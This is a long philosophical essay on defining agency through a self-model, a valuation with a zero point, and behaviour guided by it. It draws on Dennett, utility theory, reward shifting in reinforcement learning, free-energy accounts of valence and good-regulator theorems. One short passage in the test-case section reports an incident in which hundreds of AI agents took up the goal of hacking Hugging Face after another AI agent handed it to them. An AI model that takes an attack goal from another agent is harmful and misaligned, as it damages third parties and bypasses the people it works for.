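# Defining agency by valenced goals and a self-model, and the problem of formalising autonomy

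## Acts, happenings and the parts of the definition

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, rather than just undergo events or pass them on. People have it and stones don't, but there is much disagreement about cases in between, such as bacteria, thermostats, companies and chess programs. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have tried to define it. In one family of definitions, a system is an agent to the extent that it models itself, counts some states of the world as good or bad, and behaves according to those valuations. A harder question is whether such a definition also captures autonomy, which means roughly that the system's goals are its own and that it governs itself by them.

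Defining agency depends on distinguishing acts from mere happenings. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) illustrates the distinction with one person who falls off a cliff and another who dives into the ocean. The dive is something the diver does, while the fall just happens to the other person. Yet gravity and friction affect both bodies in the same way once they are in the air, so the two events differ very little physically except for a split second at the edge. An agent does not have to supply the energy for its own movement, since a gliding bird uses almost no energy of its own and still gets where it is going by letting the wind carry it. Nor is it enough to measure whether changes in the system regularly precede changes around it, because a single dive provides no sample in which to find a regularity.

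Most everyday cases are easy to sort into acts and happenings. If a gust of wind knocks you over, your fall is a happening, and getting up again is an act. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, gives examples like this, along with harder ones such as sneezing, laughing at a clown and acting in the grip of a compulsion. It is more difficult to state what the acts have in common. Defining agency as "the capacity to act" is uninformative, and "the capacity to make things happen" also covers the sun that causes sunburn and the vinegar that curdles milk. Ferrero suspects that no quick definition does better, and he declines to offer one.

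Philosophers have more often erred by defining agency too narrowly, reserving the word for intentional action, the kind a person does for a reason. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. A useful definition has to classify the clear cases correctly and then settle the unclear ones on the same grounds. It also has to avoid undefined words such as "action" and "goal", since anyone unsure whether a bacterium is an agent will be just as unsure whether it acts.

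Defining agency by its parts may not be possible. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising my arm once we take away the arm's going up. The question invites an answer of the form "movement plus something", and any definition in parts has that form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Elizabeth Anscombe and several later philosophers hold that action cannot be built out of simpler components. If they are right, a definition in parts may still help us recognise agents, but it will not explain what agency consists in.

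### The vocabulary

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the terms. It is the system, the part of the world under study, and its casing is the boundary. Its internal states include the battery charge and the contents of its memory. Inputs arrive through a bump sensor, and outputs leave through the wheels and the brush. A world-state is a complete description of the world at one time, including the dust, the furniture, and the vacuum cleaner itself. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that selects the system's next action based on what it has observed so far. A very simple policy would be to drive until it hits an obstacle, then turn and keep driving.

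Some vacuum cleaners also keep track of where they have been, so that they do not clean the same patch twice. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) uses this difference to illustrate a hierarchy of agents from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner that only turns at obstacles is at the lowest level, along with the thermostat. The record of visited patches is a rudimentary world-model, a representation of how the environment works and responds to actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, divides a world-model into an account of which states produce which observations and an account of how actions change the state. Either account can be wrong. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone leaves the pizza in traffic.

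A goal is a state or outcome that behaviour aims at, here a clean floor. The usual outward signs of a goal are that the system works around obstacles, persists after setbacks, and stops when it reaches the goal. Ferrero warns that a physical system settling into equilibrium can also look persistent. He leaves open whether outward patterns are enough or whether a goal requires an inner representation.

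### Three parts

Nothing so far gives the vacuum cleaner any stake in the clean floor. The three-part definition adds one. A system is an agent to the extent that:

1. it has a self-model, a representation of its own body, states, policy or values that it uses in choosing what to do;
2. it has a valuation, a function that gives world-states a positive, negative or neutral value for that system;
3. its behaviour follows the valuation, so that among the things it could do it tends towards those that lead, according to its own models, to states it values more.

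The phrase "to the extent" matters because each part of the definition comes in degrees. A battery reading that affects the vacuum cleaner's choice of route is a very limited self-model. A score for dirty rooms might be a valuation, or it might only record what the manufacturer wanted.

Adlam and colleagues come close to this form while asking whether a purely quantum system could be an agent. They require an agent to have a world-model that includes its own place in the world, to use that model to evaluate alternative actions, and to carry out the best one reliably. Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the bus is the rational choice if it scores higher. The agent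 needs a self-model to compare the options, because she has to model herself walking and then riding. They treat the arithmetic as an idealisation, since real people rarely calculate like this. Their numbers are also utilities, which need only rank the options, whereas a valuation must meet the stronger requirement of marking some states as good and others as bad.

This form of definition seems to have no single originator, and parts of it appear in literatures with quite different concerns. In computer science, *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) ends a survey of agent models by calling for a model of self that links an agent's preferences and possible actions to that self. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), on language models and emotion, draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for the idea that a self-model makes stakes and history the system's own rather than free-floating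 information. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) requires valence (the good or bad value a state has for a system) to rest on the system's own persistence, so a machine that optimises an externally imposed score has none. That requirement is contentious, and nothing in the three parts of the definition as stated ties value to survival.

The word "follows" in the third part also needs care. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His want and belief cause the movement, but he has not let go on purpose. One family of repairs requires that the movement would have adjusted to circumstances. A climber who was deliberately letting go would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, and the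 unnerved climber would not. On that reading, behaviour follows a valuation only when the valuation keeps guiding the behaviour after setting it off.

### Older one-line definitions

Computer scientists in the 1990s required much less of an agent, and Barandiaran and colleagues collected a number of their definitions. Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes (1994) defined it as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment". In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) required an agent to be part of an environment and to sense and act on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later.

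Russell and Norvig's definition covers only behaviour. Maes's includes "goals", which introduce something like a valuation, and Franklin and Graesser add that the agenda must be the system's own. None of these definitions requires a self-model.

Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent by Russell and Norvig's standard. Franklin and Graesser's own definition excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat does, as they admit, and so does a bacterium.

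Barandiaran and colleagues make a more basic objection that most of these definitions rely on undefined words like "sensing", "action" and "goal". Their own account requires an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its activity, and to regulate that activity by its own norms. Definitions of agency can easily become circular. The forum post *Agency, LLMs and AI Safety* defined agency in terms of autonomy, and autonomy as getting by without any outside agent, a circularity that the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna pointed out. The three-part definition under discussion only partly answers the objection about undefined words. It replaces "goal" with a valuation over world-states and "action" with output that the valuation guides, but "represents" and "good for the system" still need to be explained before anyone can say whether a thermostat qualifies.

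### Interpretive and constitutive definitions

Russell and Norvig chose the phrase "can be viewed as" deliberately, because they meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their definition is close in spirit to an interpretive one, under which a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Under a constitutive definition, a system is an agent if it has a certain inner organisation, whether or not anyone finds it useful to treat it as an agent.

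The best-known interpretive view is Dennett's (1981). *True Believers* describes three strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, we use an object's makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the object will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will further its wants in the light of its beliefs. We predict other people this way, and we can also predict that a chess computer will leave our knight alone if taking it would lose it a rook. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

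One objection to the intentional stance is that it would make everything an agent. Dennett himself gives the example of a lectern, which might be a rational agent whose one desire is to stay where it is. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power there, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Robert Nozick made the harder objection that Martians able to compute the path of every particle in our bodies could predict us without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps we are agents only to observers with limited minds. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an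 objective fact.

Most philosophers who explain action by mental states require more than this. The realist position, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is that the system must actually have the right internal states with the right content. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), a constitutive proposal, identifies the essential property as the ability to model counterfactually the outcomes of one's actions. The three-part definition is also constitutive, because a system either contains something that works as a self-model or does not.

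The two kinds of definition would disagree about a giant lookup table that listed the right output for every input and modelled nothing. Adlam and colleagues argue that no realistic system in a complex environment could work this way, because the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and aims. Dennett makes a similar point with a thermostat, whose "beliefs" are so minimal that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Levine wires one to an air conditioner in place of a heater, and it goes on chilling the room as the temperature falls. But as the device gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, Dennett argues, it gets harder to move it to another job without reorganising its insides. So predictive success looks like very weak evidence of inner organisation in simple systems, which is why people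 argue so much about thermostats, and decent evidence in rich ones.

### The test cases

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, whereas autonomy is self-government, which means that the system's conduct is its own and, on stronger readings, that its goals are too. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which works out how to reach a destination that its passenger sets. The taxi can therefore have considerable agency without any autonomy over its goals.

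Ordinary judgement is firm on only some of the cases below. A definition that counts rocks as agents or tremors as acts has failed. In the other cases, a definition may overrule ordinary judgement for a stated reason, and specialists already do this. For example, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), lists thermostats as agents alongside worms, companies and countries.

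| Case | Ordinary verdict | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Not an agent | A definition that admits it excludes nothing |
| Thermostat | Not an agent, except as a figure of speech | It corrects for disturbances, as goal-directed systems do |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Uncertain, perhaps a minimal agent | Its movement helps keep it alive, but any self-model is very thin |
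| Parkinson's tremor | A happening, in a person who is an agent | The body itself produces and powers the movement |
| Unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wanting the craving not to win | Acts, but without self-government | The craving and the wish to resist it both look like valuations |
| Corporation | An agent in law and everyday talk | Its agency may be nothing beyond that of its members |
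| Language model | Unsettled | It produces fluent text about its own goals, but training shaped that text |

Whether a language model counts as an agent depends largely on the kind of definition used. Dennett's view presents no obvious obstacle to calling an artificial system an agent. On the realist view, it is far from clear that such systems have the right internal states, and Barandiaran and colleagues thought in 2009 that they fell short of even minimal agency. Levine finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, the programs that browse, write code and carry out long tasks. When one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face after being given it by another AI agent rather than a human.

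## Valence: what makes a state good or bad for a system

The second part of the definition requires a valuation, V, that assigns each world-state a valence. V must rank the states and also have a zero that separates good states from bad ones. It is hard to find anything in a system that determines where this zero lies.

### Valence and its neighbours

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, formally define a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, meaning the probabilities of different sequences of actions and observations. In their example, a rat in a maze prefers routes that probably lead to food when it is hungry, and routes that lead to water when it is thirsty. But if every route ended in an electric shock, the rat could still have the goal of getting the mildest shock, although none of the outcomes would be good. Valence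 also occurs without a goal, as when someone walking past a bakery happens to smell fresh bread.

Preference is comparative in the same way. Someone who would rather break an arm than a leg still regards both as bad. Utilities represent preferences as numbers, and a very bad outcome can have a positive utility if the alternatives are worse.

Reward is a signal that trains a learning system, but Levine warns that the trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own utility, especially in environments unlike the one it was trained in. Suppose a robot is rewarded for touching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a course. It may come to value reaching the right-hand end instead, and would then run past the coin if someone moved it.

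Desire and enjoyment can occur separately too. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, describes findings that an animal can enjoy a sugar solution but have no motivation to seek it out. Animals and people can also pursue something without enjoying it or expecting to. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the example of addicts whose cravings overwhelm them even if they do not like the drug.

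Valence covers more than felt pleasure on at least some accounts. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a person who feels cold and goes upstairs to get a sweater. The walk is not pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater appeals to her, and Byrnes counts that appeal as positive valence.

### What choices reveal

Economists usually justify talk of utility by a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Take a finite set of outcomes, and call any probability distribution over them a lottery. A coin flip between the best outcome and the worst is one example. The theorem places four conditions on a system's preferences among lotteries:

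- Completeness: the system can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the system prefers.

If the preferences meet all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

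L ⪰ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Here L ⪰ M means that the system likes L at least as much as M, and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The system therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem also shows that u is unique, except that it can be replaced by au + b, where a is positive, without changing the preferences it describes.

This clause makes the zero point arbitrary. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 10, 4 and −2. A coin flip between the best and worst has an expected utility of 4, so the system is indifferent between the flip and the middle outcome. Subtracting 5 from each utility gives 5, −1 and −7. The flip and the middle outcome are now both worth −1, so the system is still indifferent between them. Its other preferences are also unchanged, but the middle outcome's utility has gone from positive to negative. The same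 happens with temperature scales, where −5 °C is 23 °F and the change of sign means nothing.

A system's preferences among sure outcomes show only how it ranks them. Its preferences among gambles also show how far apart the outcomes are in value, but neither kind of preference shows which outcomes are good. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022), a safe action yields 0 and a risky one is equally likely to yield a loss of 10 or a win. A system that prefers winning to safety and safety to losing might value the win at 9 or at 11. If the win is worth 11, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 and is worth taking. If the win is worth 9, the expected value is −0.5 and the safe action is better.

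Valence needs a zero point that separates good states from bad ones. Doubling every value of V, the function that assigns valence to states, would only change the unit, but adding a constant could turn bad states into good ones. V should therefore be unique up to multiplication by a positive number. A system's choices among lotteries cannot determine the zero point, even if an observer could infer the system's preferences perfectly from its behaviour.

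Writing goals as probabilities does not settle which states are good or bad for a system. Levine describes a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37 °C, meaning that its goal is a distribution that gives nearly all the probability to that reading. It finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The logarithm of this distribution can serve as a utility, up to an added constant. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so treating it as valence would make every observation bad or neutral.

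### When the zero affects behaviour

The position of the zero can affect choices in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. This is a counterexample of sorts to the view, which an economist might hold, that we can do without the zero because it makes no difference to any choice. Suppose a robot can quit, which ends the episode at once with a total of 0, or walk to a charger, which takes three steps and earns −1, −1 and +1. Walking totals −1, so the robot does better to quit. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, walking earns 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 2. Quitting still totals 0 because it involves no steps, so the robot now does better to walk.

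In episodes of fixed length, the same shift doesn't change which behaviour earns more. If every episode lasts three steps, and a robot that quits sits still and earns 0 at each step, adding 1 per step raises the total for quitting from 0 to 3 and the total for walking from −1 to 2, so quitting still earns more.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c times the number of steps to the total. If every course of action takes equally long, this doesn't change their ranking, just as adding b doesn't in the utility theorem. Otherwise, a positive c adds more to the longer courses. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. A shift of 2 makes it gain 1 per step instead, and its best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes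 the problem to the fact that the shift does not apply to terminal states, where episodes end. Zero is therefore a meaningful point on the reward scale in these tasks, because it is what the agent gets after the episode ends.

Shifting rewards can also disrupt learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In experiments on automated cyber defence, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that a shift made training with a standard algorithm highly ineffective. The algorithm applied a single limit to its updates for estimating value and for choosing actions, and the shift caused such large errors in the value estimates that the limit reduced both updates. After the researchers separated the two updates and tuned the training further, the sign of the reward was not the main factor in how well the agents performed. The effect of the shift therefore came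 mostly from engineering, and it gives no reason to think that negative rewards are bad for the agent.

Tomasik considers whether the end of an episode could mark the boundary between good and bad lives, so that an experience is positive if the system prefers it to nothing. An agent with only negative rewards would try to end its life as soon as possible, and one with positive rewards would prolong it. He finds the proposal unconvincing because he would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he would die. A simple learning agent also has no concept of death. Its behaviour depends on the number its programmer initially assigned to the death state, and it can never correct that number from experience.

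### Candidates for the zero

Tomasik prefers to place the zero point of valence between what a system seeks and what it avoids. Injury has to be something the agent wants to avoid, because if repairing an injury were rewarding, the agent would hurt itself to do more repairs. Likewise, if escaping danger were rewarding, it would look for danger. But seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another. Tomasik's example is a program that balances a pole. Its reward is 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does, and its behaviour fits equally well with seeking balance and with avoiding a fall.

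Animal brains may offer more evidence about valence. Tomasik cites a model by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in which dopamine, linked to approach, and serotonin, linked to inhibition and the avoidance of harm, have opposing roles. Carruthers goes further and holds that positive and negative valence are two different kinds of magnitude, processed in largely distinct networks. In his view, an animal can compare them and trade them off, but they do not lie on one scale around a midpoint. If he is right, a single function V is a simplification. We could define V as the positive magnitude minus the negative one, but then it would be zero both for a person who does not care about a party and for one who longs to go as much as they dread it.

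The status quo is another possible zero, with improvements counting as good and deteriorations as bad. This seems to fit much everyday talk about gains and losses. But a constant pain that the sufferer fully expects is bad, and if the zero is the present state, another hour of it counts as neutral. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, reports the psychologist Amitai Shenhav's proposal that all motivated behaviour moves towards states that the system expects to feel better and away from those it expects to feel worse. Shenhav accepted a listener's amendment that feelings, unlike vision, have no given optimum or reference point. A system that follows a gradient needs only the differences between states, so adding the same constant to every state's value would not change its course.

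Expectation gives a more exact zero. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set aside the question of conscious experience and define an agent's happiness at a step as

r + γV̂(new) − V̂(old),

where r is the reward it has just received, V̂ is its own estimate of the reward still to come, before and after the step, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent is happy when things go better than it predicted. In one of their examples, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. Say that she had put her prospects at 10, that the drink is worth 2, that her prospects are now 5, and that γ is 0.9. Her happiness is 2 + 4.5 − 10 = −3.5. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the news would hardly lower her estimate, and she would be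 happy about the drink.

Adding a constant d to every reward does not change this zero. Once the agent has relearned its estimates, each of them is higher by d/(1 − γ), and the additions cancel exactly. But the definition also implies that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however much reward that world contains. Daswani and Leike connect this with evidence that people tend to return to a baseline after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. They also tested their definition on data from a smartphone gambling experiment with 18,420 participants. It correlated with reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for the sum of the rewards. They call this inconclusive, because the expected reward was close to zero and the two measures therefore largely agreed.

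Constant pain is a problem for this definition too, because it counts a sufferer who predicts the pain correctly as being in a neutral state. Tomasik points out that learning and liking differ. After training, dopamine spikes at the cue that predicts a reward, although the main pleasure comes from consuming the reward. Prediction error therefore seems to me a good measure of how welcome news is, but a poor measure of how good a state is to be in.

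The limits of what a system can survive would set a zero point for valence that does not move with expectations. States that take the system towards breakdown would be bad for it, and states that keep it going would be good. This proposal makes survival the source of value, a claim that needs its own defence.

### Valence as a representation of value

Carruthers argues that valence represents value, in roughly the way that we can have an impression of how many birds are in a flock without counting them or having a concept of number. He means adaptive value, which depends on what has helped or harmed the organism's ancestors and on what the organism has since learned to associate with those things. His opponents, chiefly the philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, hold that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to, "more of me!" for pleasure and "less of me!" for pain.

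Much of Carruthers's case is that the command is unnecessary. Someone about to eat an apple expects it to be good to a certain degree. Her brain raises the value it has stored for apples if this one tastes better than expected, and lowers it if it tastes worse. Valence can guide this learning because it carries information about value, so even a defender of commands has to accept that it represents value. Carruthers concludes that the command adds nothing to learning or decision-making.

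He also argues that if valence were a command to do something, its signals should appear near the brain regions that prepare actions or maintain active goals. They appear instead in networks that link the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, with deeper structures such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala. And if a horrible sight carried the command "less of me!", people should automatically look away from a gruesome accident, but many find they cannot stop looking.

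I find the point about accidents weaker than the others. Byrnes says that anxious thoughts and pain persist because of involuntary attention, which he considers separate from valence. A defender of the command view could say the same about the accident.

Barlassina and Hayward object that moods such as depression are unpleasant without being about anything in particular, so there is nothing for the valence to represent as bad. Carruthers replies that nothing seems good to a depressed person, and that this fact then seems bad. He explains mixed feelings similarly. A saint applauded by a crowd may be proud of his achievements and also mortified by his pride, because he evaluates first the achievements and then the pride.

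If valence represents value, it can also misrepresent it. A person who is sick the morning after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks, even if the chicken was harmless. So "good for the system" in the definition could mean either what the system represents as good or what actually benefits it. Only the representation can guide behaviour directly, so V has to be the system's own assessment, which may be wrong.

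### Valence as a control signal

Byrnes describes valence as a brain signal that determines whether the current thought stays. If "I could open the window" comes with positive valence, the thought persists and may lead to action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches partly at random for another. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things go well and otherwise tumbles into a new direction, and he guesses that the human signal descends from a similar one in our worm-like ancestors.

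In reinforcement learning terms, the valence signal is partly a reward function and partly a value function, which estimates future rewards. Inborn circuits make the signal negative in response to pain and positive in response to eating when hungry. The signal also reflects expected rewards, so the idea of walking to a shop can have positive valence because the walk will lead to sweets.

In this account, zero valence separates the thoughts that the brain keeps from those it discards, so shifting the valence of every thought by the same amount would matter, unlike in the fixed-length episodes. Byrnes proposes that a downward shift produces symptoms much like those of depression, and that an upward shift produces symptoms like those of mania. These are hypotheses, but they show what would make the zero a fact about a system rather than a choice of scale.

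Byrnes's zero point may be the wrong one for our definition, though. He regards it as almost a tautology that we do things exactly when the thought of them has positive valence. The thought of having a tooth pulled must then have positive valence for anyone who goes through with it, even if both the extraction and the toothache are bad. His zero point separates plans worth acting on from plans worth dropping, and a plan can be worth acting on because the alternatives are worse.

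Byrnes also argues that valence belongs to thoughts, not to the actions or situations they are about. Going to the gym may appeal to me when I think of it as keeping a resolution but repel me when I think of the noise and the smell. If he is right, V takes the system's representation of a world-state as its input, so the same state can have different values depending on how the system represents it.

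### Valence as change in prediction error

A third group of theories starts from the idea that organisms work to reduce free energy, an upper limit on how surprising their sensations are, given their model of the world. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the negative of the rate at which free energy changes, so valence is positive when free energy falls, negative when it rises, and neutral when it is constant. They distinguish several emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down.

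| Emotion | Free energy |
|---|---|
| Hope | Falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | Falling more and more slowly |
| Fear | Rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | Rising more and more slowly |
| Relief | Turns from rising to falling |
| Disappointment | Turns from falling to rising |

Valence also has a function in this theory, which is to adjust how fast the system learns. When valence is negative, the world has probably changed, so the system should learn faster and give more weight to recent evidence. When it is positive, the system can learn more slowly.

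Casper Hesp and colleagues describe a related notion called affective charge. According to *Born to act*, valence is positive when the reduction of prediction error speeds up and negative when it slows down. This signal adjusts the system's confidence in the model it uses to choose actions. Hesp and colleagues have simulated this process, but according to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, it remains unclear which neural mechanisms could carry it out. In the slightly different account in *Losing Ourselves*, the system compares its rate of error reduction with the rate it expected.

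These versions can assign opposite valences to the same event. Suppose a learner expects to cut her errors by five an hour and steadily cuts them by three. The valence is positive under Joffily and Coricelli's definition, because free energy is falling, but negative when measured against the expected rate, because she is improving more slowly than she expected.

All of these accounts have trouble with constant pain. Joffily and Coricelli note that a state can be neutral despite high surprise, provided the surprise is steady. Defenders can say that pain always counts as an error because a living body never stops "expecting" to be healthy, but a large error that stays the same size is still not a change. The reply also builds what is good for the body into its expectations from the start. Joffily and Coricelli remark that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not last long. Visiting foxes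 is therefore bad because of its effect on the rabbit, and the change in free energy is at most how the rabbit registers that effect.

### Must valence be felt?

I think Carruthers gives the best argument that valence can occur without feeling. Someone proofreading an article reads the word "island" and finds herself daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. The word stirs memories she is not yet aware of, and her brain evaluates them positively before she feels anything. Because of that evaluation, the memories attract her attention and become conscious. Carruthers adds that people can acquire likes and dislikes from stimuli they do not consciously notice.

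The best argument that valence requires feeling comes from the problem of the zero. We could know every signal and movement of the pole-balancing program and still be unable to say whether it is reaching good states or only avoiding bad ones. But a person in pain knows that her state is bad without comparing it with her expectations or with the alternatives. So perhaps the feeling makes the state bad, and a system that feels nothing has preferences but no states that are good or bad for it.

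Someone who thinks valence need not be felt can answer that the person is also organised differently from the program, with separate machinery for approach and avoidance instead of a single number. That difference might determine whether her state is good or bad, and feeling might be how she finds out. *Consciousness in active inference* tries to avoid the choice between organisation and feeling by arguing that felt experience rests on a system's estimate of how far to trust its own model for action. On that view, evaluating its situation in this way would make a system feel something. The view depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, and the three-part definition does not need it. The definition requires only a valuation that guides behaviour and has a zero, which leaves open whether beings without felt valence could be agents.

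## Self-models: what a system represents about itself

The first part of the definition requires a self-model, M, which the system uses to choose what to do. A valuation can rank the results of an action, but the expected result often depends on the system itself. For example, cleaning the far end of the house is a good plan for a robot vacuum cleaner if its battery is full, but a bad one if the battery is nearly flat.

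### Grades of self-model

The simplest self-models represent a boundary or a body. A vacuum cleaner that stores its own width can work out which gaps it will fit through. If someone attaches a wider brush without updating the stored width, the cleaner will get stuck.

A system may also represent its current internal states, such as its battery charge or temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a centre in a cow's brain that responds to the cow's own state, making the muscles and liver produce more heat when blood temperature falls. Nerves in the skin respond to the state of the world, so if icy air blows past the cow, they detect the cold and the cow's temperature rises without falling first.

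A system at the next grade represents its own policy, or what it tends to do. Someone who knows she will switch off her alarm and go back to sleep can put it on the other side of the room. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) mentions a robot with a "Consequence Engine", which models the robot itself to predict the results of its actions, then uses this to predict what another agent will do.

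A system can represent its own values too. A person might turn down a better-paid job because she believes she cares more about free evenings than about money. She could be wrong about that, and she may or may not approve of having that preference. A chess program scores positions, so it has something like values, but it usually doesn't represent the fact that it scores them that way.

Finally, a system can represent itself as something that can change. A beginner practises the piano because she expects to play better next year. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an AI agent with a written record of its identity, goals, competence, uncertainty, history and improvement process. The agent consults this record before it acts and updates it afterwards, using only traceable evidence. It can propose changes to parts of itself, but it cannot edit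 its permissions or its shutdown mechanism.

A system can have one of these grades of self-model without the earlier ones. For example, a language model has no body to represent, but it might represent something about its own policy, and researchers have tried to test whether it does.

### Being a model and having one

A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is a model of the building because their shapes correspond. But the replica doesn't have a model of anything, since nothing in it uses that correspondence. An architect who uses a mental picture of the cathedral to plan repairs does have a model of it. This difference matters for self-models because everything corresponds perfectly to itself, so if correspondence were enough, every object, even a stone, would have a perfect self-model.

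Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is about being a model. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances so as to keep outcomes steady, as a control tower does at an airport. Let S be the events in the regulated system and R the regulator's responses. Each pair of an event and a response produces an outcome in a set Z. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible. Their theorem states that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a mapping

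h: S → R,

so it always gives the same response to the same event. They count such a regulator as a model of the system, because its actions are the system's events as seen through h.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, but sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. We could then shift some probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely. This would lower the entropy, which we assumed was already as low as possible. So all the regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest.

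This falls short of the title's claim about every good regulator. A regulator with two equally good heaters could choose between them by coin toss and do just as well, without following such a mapping. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call them "unnecessarily complex". A more serious problem is that h might assign the same response to every event. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, therefore deny that following a fixed rule is meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, because a control tower that made every flight crash would have an outcome entropy of zero, the best possible score.

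Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, have also produced many devices that work with no apparent model. Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly, so they turn towards a light without anything like a map.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers these cases by using a different notion of model. Their agent has a set of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its next state depends on the current one and on what its sensors detect. An observer decides which combinations of agent state x and environment state y count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set K of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to the agent in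 each state:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}.

An agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x in K. Take a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, with the heater on below 22 and off otherwise. Its "on" state amounts to a belief that the room is between 19 and 22. When the sensor switches the heater off, the belief changes to between 22 and 25. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently, meaning that the new belief never rules out an environment state that the old belief and the sensor reading allow. The beliefs also always imply that things are going well. Conversely, any agent that an observer can interpret in this way, with a model that matches its environment, is a good regulator.

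Virgo and colleagues admit that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the world is somewhere in K. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as the evidence rules out suspects. Braitenberg's vehicles presumably fall somewhere in between. The theorem covers all of them, so it gives us no reason to think that a good regulator contains an interesting model.

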